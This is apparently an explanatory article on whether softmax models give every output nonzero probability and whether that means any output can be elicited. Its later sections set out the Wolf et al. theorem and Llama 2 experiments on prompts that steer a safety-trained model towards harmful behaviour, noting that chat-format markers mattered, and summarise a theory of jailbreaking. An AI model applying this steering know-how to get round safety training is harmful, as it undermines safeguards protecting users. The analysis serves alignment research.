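# Does a softmax language model give every output a nonzero probability, and can every output therefore be elicited?

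## How a language model turns a prompt into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run such a network repeatedly. Each time, the network computes the probabilities, a separate procedure picks one piece, and the system adds that piece to the end of the text. The prompt is the text that a person supplies at the start. The network computes the probabilities with a function called the softmax, which never returns zero in exact arithmetic. Some arguments about AI safety start from this fact: if every possible output has some probability, then for any output, even a harmful one, there is a prompt that can elicit it. Whether that conclusion follows depends on both the mathematics and the systems that companies actually run.

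### Tokens, logits and the softmax

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character. A model has a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual size of this list at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words are split into several. In an example from Columbia University's course on natural language processing, "undoubtedly" stays whole while the spelling "beeaaaach" is split into pieces. In the extreme case, a word is split into its characters or bytes, so a model can spell out a word that its vocabulary lacks.

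For each token in the vocabulary, the network computes a logit, a score that can be any real number. In the final step, as Aboulalaâ describes it, the network compresses all the preceding text into a list of typically one thousand to ten thousand numbers. Each token has its own list of the same length. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's logit.

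The softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(v) = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^c, which cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. These gaps are measured in nats. If one token's logit is g nats higher than another's, that token is e^g times as likely. One nat is a factor of about 2.7, and ten nats is a factor of about 22,000.

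The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and four candidate next words. "All" has a logit of 1.2 and gets a probability of 0.44, while "that", the least likely of the four, has a logit of −0.5 and still gets 0.08. These logits are too close together to show what happens to very unlikely tokens. Suppose instead that a model with only five tokens, A to E, produces the logits 5, 4, 2, 0 and −20 after some prompt.

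| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.413 | 0.702 |
| B | 4 | 54.598 | 0.258 |
| C | 2 | 7.389 | 0.035 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.0047 |
| E | −20 | 0.00000000206 | 0.00000000000975 |
| Sum | | 211.400 | 1 |

Each probability is the entry in the third column divided by 211.400. For A that is 148.413 / 211.400, or 0.702. For E it is about 9.75 × 10^−12, roughly 1 in 100 billion. E lies 25 nats below A, so A is e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely. Deleting E from the vocabulary would raise the other four probabilities by about one part in 100 billion.

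### The probability of a whole text

An output is usually many tokens long, and its probability is a product. The first factor is the probability of the first token given the prompt, the second is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

with the prompt standing in front of every condition. If the five logits above stayed the same at every step, the output A, A, E would have a probability of 0.702 × 0.702 × 9.75 × 10^−12, about 1 in 200 billion. Long outputs have small probabilities even when nothing in them is odd. Ten As in a row, the likeliest ten-token string in this toy model, would turn up about 3 times in 100.

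In a real model the logits change as the text grows, because the network recomputes them from the lengthened text. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is very likely to come first, and once it has been added to the text, "Darwin" may well be the most probable next token. E's logit also depends on the prompt. It is −20 after one prompt, but might be −3 or 6 after another.

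The vocabulary also contains an end-of-sequence token, which marks where the output ends. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) makes this token's probability the final factor in the product, so the probability of a complete text includes the probability of stopping there. The token also allows the probabilities of all finite texts to add up to one, but they do not always do so. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives a toy model in which, once the symbol b appears, only b can follow. The output then never ends, so every finite string that contains b has probability zero. A softmax over finite logits cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero, and Aboulalaâ points to a proof that the usual families of models do not lose probability to endless texts in this way.

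### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a decoding rule picks a token from it. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which in the example is A. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model with the same context gives the same string, and that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, which means picking a token at random in proportion to its probability.

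Aboulalaâ explains sampling with a line segment of length one, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose piece contains it. With the five tokens in order, A covers 0 to 0.702, B continues to 0.9603, C to 0.9953, and D covers nearly all the rest. E has the last piece, which is about a hundred-billionth of the segment. According to Columbia University's *Generation*, the computer repeats the draw until it picks the end-of-sequence token or the output reaches a maximum length.

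Many systems have an adjustable temperature, T, a positive number that divides every logit, and therefore every gap between logits, before the softmax is applied. At T = 0.5, the 25-nat gap between A and E becomes 50 nats, and E's probability falls to about 1 in 6 × 10^21. At T = 2, the gap shrinks to 12.5 nats, and E comes up about once in 500,000 draws, some 200,000 times as often as at T = 1. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, the token probabilities approach equality.

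No positive temperature reduces a token's probability to zero, but rounding can make it look that way. Jurafsky and Martin's chart of their four words at T = 0.1 shows a probability of 0 for both "your" and "that", but the values calculated from the logits are about 1.6 in 100,000 for "your" and about 4 in 100 million for "that".

### The context window and the system prompt

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that it can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models. Everything in a request counts towards the limit: the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation, documents, tool descriptions, and the output, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's servers reject the request. If the output reaches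 the limit, generation stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output.

The user also doesn't control all the text in the context window. The operator of a service places a system prompt before the user's input, and the user cannot remove it. Jurafsky and Martin give a minimal example, which describes the model as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and instructs it to answer concisely. When a user then asks for the capital of France, the network receives the instruction and the question as one continuous text. Real system prompts are much longer. The one for Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, has 1,700 words and includes a statement that Claude does not provide information for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

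Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's website and mobile apps supply a system prompt at the start of every conversation, which includes information such as the current date. The same question typed on Monday and Tuesday can therefore reach the network in different contexts and produce slightly different logits. The word "prompt" can mean either the user's text or the whole context, and the probabilities depend on the whole context.

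### Two distributions, and two senses of "reachable"

"The probability of an output" can refer to either of two distributions. The model distribution is the one the softmax defines in exact arithmetic at temperature 1, before any decoding rule is applied. The deployed distribution gives the probabilities with which outputs actually occur, given the decoding rule, the temperature and the hardware's arithmetic. Greedy decoding can make the two differ greatly without changing the model. In the example, B has a probability of 0.258 in the model distribution, but under greedy decoding the deployed distribution gives A a probability of 1 and B, C, D and E a probability of 0.

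*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) treats reachability as a property of the model and its decoding rule together, so changing either can make a token reachable or unreachable. Users often cannot choose the decoding rule. For example, the AWS reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature customers may set for that model. The hardware also introduces unintended differences. According to Columbia University's notes, large services compute with low-precision numbers, and small variations in the calculation can build up and change the text. The notes add that the resulting variation would be hard to characterize, and that it means such a service does not sample exactly from the distribution that training produced.

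An output is technically reachable if at least one permitted prompt gives it a probability above zero in the deployed distribution. *GenCtrl* (2026), which applies control theory to generative models, similarly defines the reachable outputs from a given starting prompt as those that some sequence of further inputs leads to. Under either definition, a single working prompt is enough to show that an output is reachable, but showing that it is unreachable requires ruling out every prompt.

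An output is practically reachable if it is likely enough to occur within a stated number of attempts. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use a similar distinction between possible and practically reachable outputs to measure how extra training affects a model's reasoning. They observe that an untruncated softmax with finite logits gives every permitted finite output a positive probability, but many correct answers are so improbable that sampling effectively never produces them. If an output has probability s on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. This chance is close to zero when s is far below 1/n.

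In their measurements, a small model solved 12% of a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles at the first attempt and all of them when it had 2,048 attempts at each. On a leg-counting task, the same model's success rate rose from 4% to only 40% with 1,024 attempts. Token E would have a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of appearing even once in a million independent draws at temperature 1. Plain sampling in exact arithmetic can technically reach E from this prompt, but a million draws are too few to make that practical.

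### The question

E's positive probability in the table does not guarantee that someone can make the model produce it. A user could send the same prompt repeatedly until E is drawn, or look for a different prompt that raises E's logit from −20 to near the highest. But the table shows the model distribution after one prompt, while the user samples from the deployed distribution. Four things may prevent the user from getting E: truncation of unlikely tokens by the decoding rule, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the finite set of random numbers that a generator can supply, and limits on which prompts the user may write.

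## Why softmax gives every output a positive probability, and how small it can be

Softmax exponentiates each token's logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential of a finite logit is positive, however negative the logit is, so each token's probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

A text of n tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token, also has positive probability, because its probability is a product of n such fractions, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. Full support means that every token, and hence every finite output, has a probability above zero. The proof doesn't depend on the prompt, the training data or the meaning of the text, so it applies to instructions for building a weapon as well as to a thousand commas in a row, even before the model is trained.

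The proof fails if a logit is minus infinity, because e^−∞ is zero. The network cannot produce that value in exact arithmetic, because it only combines finite numbers in ways that give finite results. But software that runs after the network can set a logit to minus infinity, which is called masking. Developers do this to ban a word or to force the output into a format where only certain characters may come next. If token E in the five-token example were masked, hardly any user would notice, but every text containing E would have probability zero.

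### Positive after every prompt, but how small?

A probability can be positive at every step and still shrink towards zero as the text grows. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* gives an example with a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Its only tokens are "a" and the end-of-sequence token. After t letters, "a" has a logit of t and the end-of-sequence token has a logit of 0, so the chance of stopping is 1/(e^t + 1). That is 1/2 at the start, 0.27 after one letter and about 1 in 22,000 after ten. The chance is always positive, but it falls so fast that the model stops in only about 70% of runs and writes "a" forever in the other 30%.

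Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, cannot do this. The same paper contains a proof that a transformer's end-of-sequence probability stays above some fixed positive number, however long the text. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in the text, outputs a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers). A weighted average is never longer than the longest vector that went into it, so adding more text cannot make the output grow without limit. The remaining operations are continuous and treat each position separately, so the final vectors all stay inside one closed, bounded region. A continuous function reaches its minimum on such a region, and the softmax never outputs zero, so the minimum probability is positive. The same argument applies to any other token.

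### Calculating a floor

That proof shows that a floor exists but doesn't give its value, which we can bound using the last steps of the network. Before computing the logits, a typical model normalises its hidden vector h, the list of numbers that represents the preceding text. The standard operation is layer normalisation, which Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) define in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. It subtracts the average of the vector's d entries from each entry, rescales the vector to length √d, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The factors and constants are the same for every prompt, so the normalised vector's length is at most a fixed number R, which is √d times the largest absolute value of any factor, plus the length of the vector of constants. The same bound holds for RMSNorm, a common variant that skips the subtraction.

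Each token v also has a fixed output vector w_v. Let W be the length of the longest one. The logit of v is h · w_v, the product of the two vectors, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size cannot exceed the product of their lengths:

|z_v| = |h · w_v| ≤ RW

Every logit therefore lies between −RW and RW. In the worst case for a token, its own logit is −RW and all the terms in the denominator are as large as e^(RW), so

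P(v) ≥ e^(−RW) / (V × e^(RW)) = e^(−2RW) / V

The prompt does not appear in this formula because it can affect the logits only through h, and normalisation limits the size of h. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization* uses a similar bound for the end-of-sequence token of recurrent networks. The exponent in that bound contains the largest distance between that token's output vector and any other token's. This distance is at most 2W, so the paper's bound is slightly tighter.

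The floor depends heavily on the model's weights. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on a family of downloadable models, lists a hidden vector of 2,304 entries for the smallest model, so √d is 48. If all the model's learned factors were 1, it added no constants and its longest output vector had length 1, then with a vocabulary of 256,000 the floor would be e^(−96)/256,000, or about 8 in 10^48. Output vectors twice as long would lower it to less than 2 in 10^89. A token's probability is unlikely to be as low as the floor, because its output vector would have to point directly away from h while nearly all the others pointed directly along h.

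### Models that cap their logits

Gemma 2 has a floor that can be calculated without knowing its weights. Its last layer passes every logit through the function

z → 30 × tanh(z/30)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any real number to between −1 and 1, so the capped logits lie between −30 and 30. Small logits barely change (10 becomes 9.6), while large ones shrink much more (40 becomes 26.1 and −100 becomes −29.9). The gap between the last two shrinks from 140 nats to 56, so the token with the lower logit goes from about 10^61 times less likely than the other to about 10^24 times less likely. The order of the tokens stays the same.

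The cap matters in ordinary use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests a formula that predicts the largest effect of an intervention on a model's internal state. The formula's typical error was between 2.1% and 5.6% for models without a cap, but 28% for Gemma 2, which has one. Removing the cap without changing the weights eliminated most of the difference.

Google DeepMind has not used the cap consistently. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 replaces Gemma 2's capping with a different method of keeping numbers in range inside the attention layers. The documentation of the Gemma software library lists no final cap for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma 4 has a final cap again, and the documentation of fairseq2, a Meta software library, lists it as 30, with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. The cap is a software setting, so anyone who runs the downloaded model can switch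 it off.

With a cap of 30 and 256,000 tokens, the worst case is a logit of −30 against 30 for all the others:

P(v) ≥ e^(−60) / 256,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^(−32)

A token at this floor would take about 900 trillion years to appear on average, at a billion draws a second. The cap also prevents any token from reaching a probability of 1. Even when one token has a logit of 30 and all the others have −30, the others have a combined probability of about 2 in 10^21.

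For a particular output of 1,000 tokens, the floor is the single-token floor raised to the 1,000th power, or about 10^(−31,466). Picking 1,000 tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary would produce the same text with a probability of about 10^(−5,408), so the minimum probability that full support guarantees for a long output is far lower than its probability under random choice. Many outputs are far above the floor, but we can't tell from the proof which ones.

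Temperature also changes the floor, because it divides the logits after they are capped, which makes the exponent −60/T. At T = 0.5 the single-token floor drops to about 3 in 10^58, and at T = 2 it rises to about 4 in 10^19.

### Training lowers probabilities without removing them

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, adjusting it to reduce a loss calculated at each position. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log P(v), where v is the token that actually comes next in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 nats, and a probability of 10^(−11) gives about 25. If a token appeared even once where the model had given it a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite.

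That protects only the tokens that appear. For the others, the loss falls as their probability falls, and training pushes their logits down. But the strength of the push on an absent token's logit equals the token's current probability, so it weakens as the token becomes less likely. In the five-token example, if the next token in the text is A, the push on B's logit has a strength of 0.258, while the push on E's is about 10^(−11). A probability of zero would require a logit of minus infinity, which a finite number of finite steps can't reach. Training therefore leaves a small probability on almost everything, which some researchers regard as mere smoothing over gaps in the training data.

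Google DeepMind trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. According to *Gemma 2*, the loss at each position is

−Σ_v P_teacher(v) × log P_student(v)

If the teacher uses an unmasked softmax, every P_teacher(v) is positive. The loss would then be infinite if the student's probability for any token were zero, even a token that never occurs in the training text.

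Later training often uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score, or reward. Many versions add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. Wu and colleagues write the objective in a form that, for one prompt, amounts to maximising

Σ_y π(y) × [ r(y) − (1/β) × log(π(y)/q(y)) ]

where y runs over all outputs, q(y) is an output's probability under the starting model, π(y) is its probability under the new one, and r(y) is its reward. The constant β is positive, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The average of log(π(y)/q(y)) under π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

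The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y) = q(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y q(y) × e^(βr(y))

To see why, take the logarithm of this equation and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y)/q(y)) + log Z]. Putting that into the objective cancels q and leaves

(1/β) × [log Z − KL(π, π*)]

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the divergence is zero and π equals π*.

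The optimal probability of each output is therefore its old probability times e^(βr(y))/Z, a factor that is positive for any finite reward. Suppose β is 10 and a safety reward gives harmful outputs one point less than harmless ones. Each harmful output becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times rarer relative to the harmless ones. If harmful outputs made up 1 in 1,000 responses before, they would make up about 1 in 22 million afterwards. Only a reward of negative infinity would reduce their probability to zero. An output that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero, whatever its reward.

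Real training only approximates this optimum, and Wu and colleagues describe the penalty as optional. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. A softmax with finite logits can approach that distribution but never equal it, so every output keeps a positive probability. That probability can still become too small for the output to appear in any realistic number of attempts.

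Training can move the floor because it changes the weights, and therefore R and W, unless the model caps its logits. In Gemma 2, which does, safety training cannot lower a token's probability below about 3 in 10^32 at temperature 1, as long as the cap is in place and nobody masks the token.

### Functions that output exact zeros

Full support is a consequence of choosing the softmax, and other functions also turn logits into probabilities. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

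P(v) = max(z_v − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the logits 5, 4, 2, 0 and −20, τ is 4, so A gets a probability of 1 and the other four tokens get exactly 0, including B, which has a probability of more than a quarter under softmax.

Entmax is a family of functions with an adjustable number α. It is softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. A common choice between them is α = 1.5, which gives P(v) = max(z_v/2 − τ, 0)², with τ again chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the same logits, τ is about 1.59.

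| Token | Logit | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.702 | 0.831 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.258 | 0.169 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.0047 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −20 | 9.75 × 10^(−12) | 0 | 0 |

These zeros occur in exact arithmetic and without any masking. They make the cross-entropy loss unusable, because it is infinite whenever the next token in the training text has probability zero. Developers who train models with sparsemax or entmax therefore use loss functions that stay finite in that case.

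A sparsemax output layer does not guarantee that every text has positive probability, so we cannot infer from full support that every text can be elicited. A text with zero probability under one prompt may still have positive probability under another, because the zeros depend on the logits and the logits depend on the prompt. Token E has zero probability here because its logit is 24 nats below the threshold, and a prompt that raised the logit above the threshold would give E a positive probability.

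## From positive probability to a prompt that elicits the output

Repeating one prompt until a rare output appears can take far longer than using a prompt that makes the output likely. An output with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to appear, or about 100 billion attempts for token E in the five-token example. If another prompt raised E's logit from −20 to 6 and left the other four logits unchanged, E would have a probability of 0.66 and would usually appear within two attempts.

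Full support guarantees only that repeated sampling will eventually produce E, and only if the decoding rule leaves the model distribution unchanged. It keeps p above zero after every prompt, but p could be the same after all of them. For example, if the learned scale factors in a network's last normalisation layer are all zero, the layer outputs only its bias terms, whatever the prompt. The logits are then always the same, and so is the probability of E.

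A model could also resist steering and still be useful. For example, a hypothetical model could answer questions well but have a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 that its next sentence is harmful, whatever text comes before it. A user who tries a thousand times will probably see a harmful sentence, but no prompt makes one more likely. This model has full support, so full support alone doesn't imply that every output has a prompt that elicits it. That conclusion requires a further premise about how the model responds to prompts, such as surjectivity, the property that some input produces each possible output.

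### Text from two sources

The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) assumes considerably more than full support. The paper's abstract can suggest that full support is enough, because it describes the result as covering any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of exhibiting.

They give every sentence a score B between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They then assume that the model distribution P is a mixture:

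P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a distribution over ill-behaved text, P₊ is a distribution over better-behaved text, and α is a number between 0 and 1. We can picture the model tossing a biased coin once, before it writes anything. With probability α, the whole text comes from P₋, and otherwise it comes from P₊. A harmful first sentence is therefore evidence that the rest will be harmful too. In the thought experiment above, the model instead tosses a new coin for every sentence, so a harmful sentence doesn't change the probability that the next one is harmful.

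Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by noting that the training data comes from many sources. A model that reproduces the statistics of its data would be a weighted sum of distributions, one per source, and we could sort the sources into a bad group and a good group.

The theorem needs two more quantities, β and γ. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, after a prompt of any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ for the next sentence is more than β nats on average. Each new sentence from P₋ therefore adds evidence about which distribution the text comes from. γ is a negative number, and the average score of P₋ must be γ or lower after every prompt.

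Theorem 1 then states that, for any positive ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs to be only

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

sentences long. The length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences.

The theorem covers only the next sentence, which Wolf and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that the same reasoning could cover longer outputs with a paragraph as the unit and different values of α and β. The theorem is also about eliciting a kind of behaviour, whereas the claim that every output can be elicited is about particular texts. Under the theorem, a prompt can at most make the model write as P₋ would. If P₋ would produce a certain set of instructions once in a million responses, a perfectly steered model would do the same. Making a chosen text likely would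 require a component that makes that text likely.

### How the prompt changes the weights

The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. Before any prompt, the odds that the text comes from P₋ are α/(1 − α). After a prompt s, they are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so a prompt that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊ shifts the odds towards P₋. Let w be the resulting probability that P₋ is the source. The model's distribution over the next sentence is then w times that of P₋ plus 1 − w times that of P₊.

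We can show that a suitable prompt exists by drawing a prompt s of n sentences from P₋ and taking the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). Both probabilities are products with one factor per sentence, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per sentence. The average of each term is a KL divergence, which is more than β by assumption, so the sum averages more than βn. At least one prompt must reach that average, and for that prompt the odds in favour of P₋ grow by a factor of more than e^(βn).

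The odds limit how far the model's behaviour can differ from that of P₋. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so the model's average score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2(1 − w). Since 1 − w is less than e^(−βn)/α, the difference is below ε once n reaches (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 2)/β. Wolf and colleagues have log 4 in place of log 2 because their proof is looser.

They suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β, based on their experiments. The prompt is longest when log 1/α = 30 and β = 5. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives (30 + 2.30 + 1.39)/5, or about 6.7 sentences, which rounds up to seven. The table shows how the weight of P₋ changes if each sentence contributes exactly 5 nats.

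| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of P₋ | Weight of P₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0.000000000000094 |
| 2 | −20 | 0.0000000021 |
| 4 | −10 | 0.000045 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.0067 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Without a prompt, a user would need about 10 trillion attempts on average to get one text from P₋. With a seven-sentence prompt, nearly every attempt would produce one. Most of the increase in probability happens between the fifth sentence and the seventh, so a tester who stopped after four would almost never see such a text. At the other end of the range, with log 1/α = 18 and β = 20, two sentences are enough.

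The theorem guarantees only that one such prompt exists, but Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long prompts from P₋ work. Their proof assumes that the variance of log P₋(s)/P₊(s) grows by less than a fixed amount, σ², per sentence. For one behaviour, they estimated β = 20 and σ² = 50. With those values, log 1/α = 30 and ε = 0.1, a prompt of more than five sentences drawn at random from P₋ succeeds at least 90% of the time.

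The theorem also extends to models with a fixed system prompt, to conversations, and to services that generate several responses and show the user only the best-scoring one. Choosing the best of n responses adds (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt. With 100 responses and β = 5, that is less than one extra sentence.

### What full support leaves out

The proof needs a single value of α that works for texts of every length, and full support does not guarantee that one exists. The following argument uses only the definitions in Wolf and colleagues' paper, but it does not appear there.

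Suppose that every text has N sentences and that sentences have a maximum length, so the number of possible texts is finite. Choose any distribution over these texts as P₋. For each text s that P₋ can produce, calculate P(s)/P₋(s). Full support makes all these ratios positive, and a finite list of positive numbers has a smallest member that is also positive. Let α be half of it, and define

P₊(s) = (P(s) − αP₋(s)) / (1 − α)

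Our choice of α ensures that αP₋(s) is at most half of P(s) for every text s. P₊ is therefore positive for every text, and its probabilities add up to one. So full support does let us write the model as a mixture, whatever P₋ we choose.

But this mixture is too weak to be useful. P₊(s) is at least P(s)/2, which is at least αP₋(s), so P₋(s)/P₊(s) is at most 1/α for every text. The logarithm of that ratio averages more than βN over N-sentence texts from P₋, as in the proof of Theorem 1. It follows that

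βN < log 1/α

Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt longer than (log 1/α)/β, and therefore longer than N, so the prompt is too long for the model to process.

In the thought experiment, let N be 10, and let P₋ be the model's own distribution restricted to texts in which every sentence is harmful. The model writes ten harmful sentences in a row with a probability of 1 in 10^30, so α is half of that. Each harmful sentence is about 6.9 nats of evidence for P₋. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10.6 sentences, but the texts have only ten. After a prompt of nine harmful sentences, the weight of P₋ has risen from 5 in 10^31 to 1 in 2,000, but the probability that the tenth sentence is harmful is still only 1 in 1,000.

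Choosing a different α can't repair the inference in general. If any mixture gave a short enough prompt for this model, Theorem 1 would imply that the prompt steers it, but we know that no prompt does. Allowing longer texts doesn't help, because α falls by a factor of 1,000 with each additional sentence. With no limit on length, no positive α works for this P₋.

Research on sequence prediction had already separated the two conditions. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, ask when one probability distribution, ρ, learns to predict sequences that come from another, μ. They say that ρ dominates μ with coefficients c_n if

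ρ(x₁, …, x_n) ≥ c_n × μ(x₁, …, x_n)

for every sequence of n symbols. Full support guarantees that some positive c_n exists for each n. Wolf and colleagues' mixture is the much stronger case in which c_n equals α for every n.

Two predictors of coin tosses show the difference. The first always gives heads a probability of 1/2. The second uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. Both give every finite sequence a positive probability. If the first 98 tosses are all heads, Laplace's rule gives another head a probability of 99%, while the first predictor still gives it 50%. For any μ, the first predictor's coefficients are at least 2^(−n) and can shrink exponentially. For coins with a constant bias, Laplace's rule has coefficients of 1/(n + 1), which shrink far more slowly.

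Ryabko and Hutter prove that the total KL divergence of μ from ρ over n steps, averaged over sequences from μ, is at most log(1/c_n). If c_n shrinks more slowly than exponentially, this bound grows more slowly than n, and the average divergence per step falls to zero. A constant c_n gives a stronger form of convergence. For prompts, this means that α can shrink with length. If it shrinks slowly enough, a model given enough text from P₋ will still come to imitate P₋ on average. Full support alone allows α to shrink exponentially, and then the model may never adapt.

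A later theory of jailbreaking, which means using a prompt to get around a model's safety training, does not rely on every output having a nonzero probability. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, treat the model's outputs as longer passages, where earlier theory had treated them as single sentences. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous procedure, and a query, the wording around it, which the attacker may change. For a given concept, they assume that the model's possible outputs are a small set of mostly relevant passages, so "Paris" would not be a possible answer to a request for a computer program. They also assume that safety training leaves the harmful passages in that set. From these and other assumptions, they prove that an attacker can find a query that jailbreaks the model. The proof depends on harmful passages remaining possible answers after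 safety training, which is an assumption about what the model has learned, not about the softmax.

### The experiment on Llama 2

In 2023 Wolf and colleagues tested whether real models resemble the mixture, using Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Nobody knows how to extract a component like P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements that express a bad attitude and used the copy as a stand-in. They did this for two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

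They sampled prompts from the stand-in, fed them to the original chat model without a system prompt, and measured the KL divergence of the stand-in from the chat model as the prompts grew longer. For agreeableness, the divergence fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences. From that line they estimated (log 1/α)/β to be about 3, so they expected the behaviour to change after about three sentences. They then generated 32 responses after each sentence of ten prompts and classified each response by hand from its first sentence. All the responses were good after one sentence, and bad responses became common at about the predicted length.

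The experiment shows that short prompts from a fine-tuned copy could change this model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model is a mixture with the estimated α. Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α as the line's height at zero sentences, L. A straight line that reaches zero at three sentences has heights of L, 2L/3 and L/3 after zero, one and two sentences, which add up to 2L. If the stand-in were a true component, Ryabko and Hutter's inequality would limit this total to log 1/α, so log 1/α would have to be at least twice the estimate. Wolf and colleagues do say that their values are approximate and that the stand-in is not a true component.

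The model's behaviour also depended on the format of the text. For the prompts that changed its behaviour, they had trained the stand-in on statements separated by the markers that Llama 2's chat format puts around a user's message. When they instead separated the statements with a full stop and a new line, the chat model continued to behave well, and the divergence stayed at about 20 nats or more as the prompts grew. They used this result to estimate β, with the chat model as P₊, but it also limits how much of this second stand-in the chat model can contain. By the same inequality, each sentence at 20 nats lowers the largest possible α by a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. The limit on α therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of sentences, as full support permits, at least over the lengths they tested.

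Wolf and colleagues offer further evidence for the mixture from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A simple classifier could use the model's internal vectors to tell good statements from bad ones, with an average accuracy of 95% across about 100 behaviours. This suggests that the model represents the difference between good and bad statements, but it does not show whether α stays above a fixed value as texts get longer.

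They also repeated the prompting experiment on the version of Llama 2 13B without safety training, and estimated a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would lower α and raise β. The lower α would lengthen the guaranteed prompt, but the higher β could more than offset this. For example, if training raised log 1/α from 10 to 30 and β from 1 to 5, the guaranteed prompt for ε = 0.1 would shrink from 13.7 sentences to 6.7.

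### Later tests of the Bayesian account

Newer experiments support the idea that examples in a prompt act like evidence, but suggest the evidence accumulates more slowly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in a particular persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. This probability rose along an S-shaped curve, as Bayes' rule predicts, but the log-odds grew in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power less than one, so later examples added less than earlier ones.

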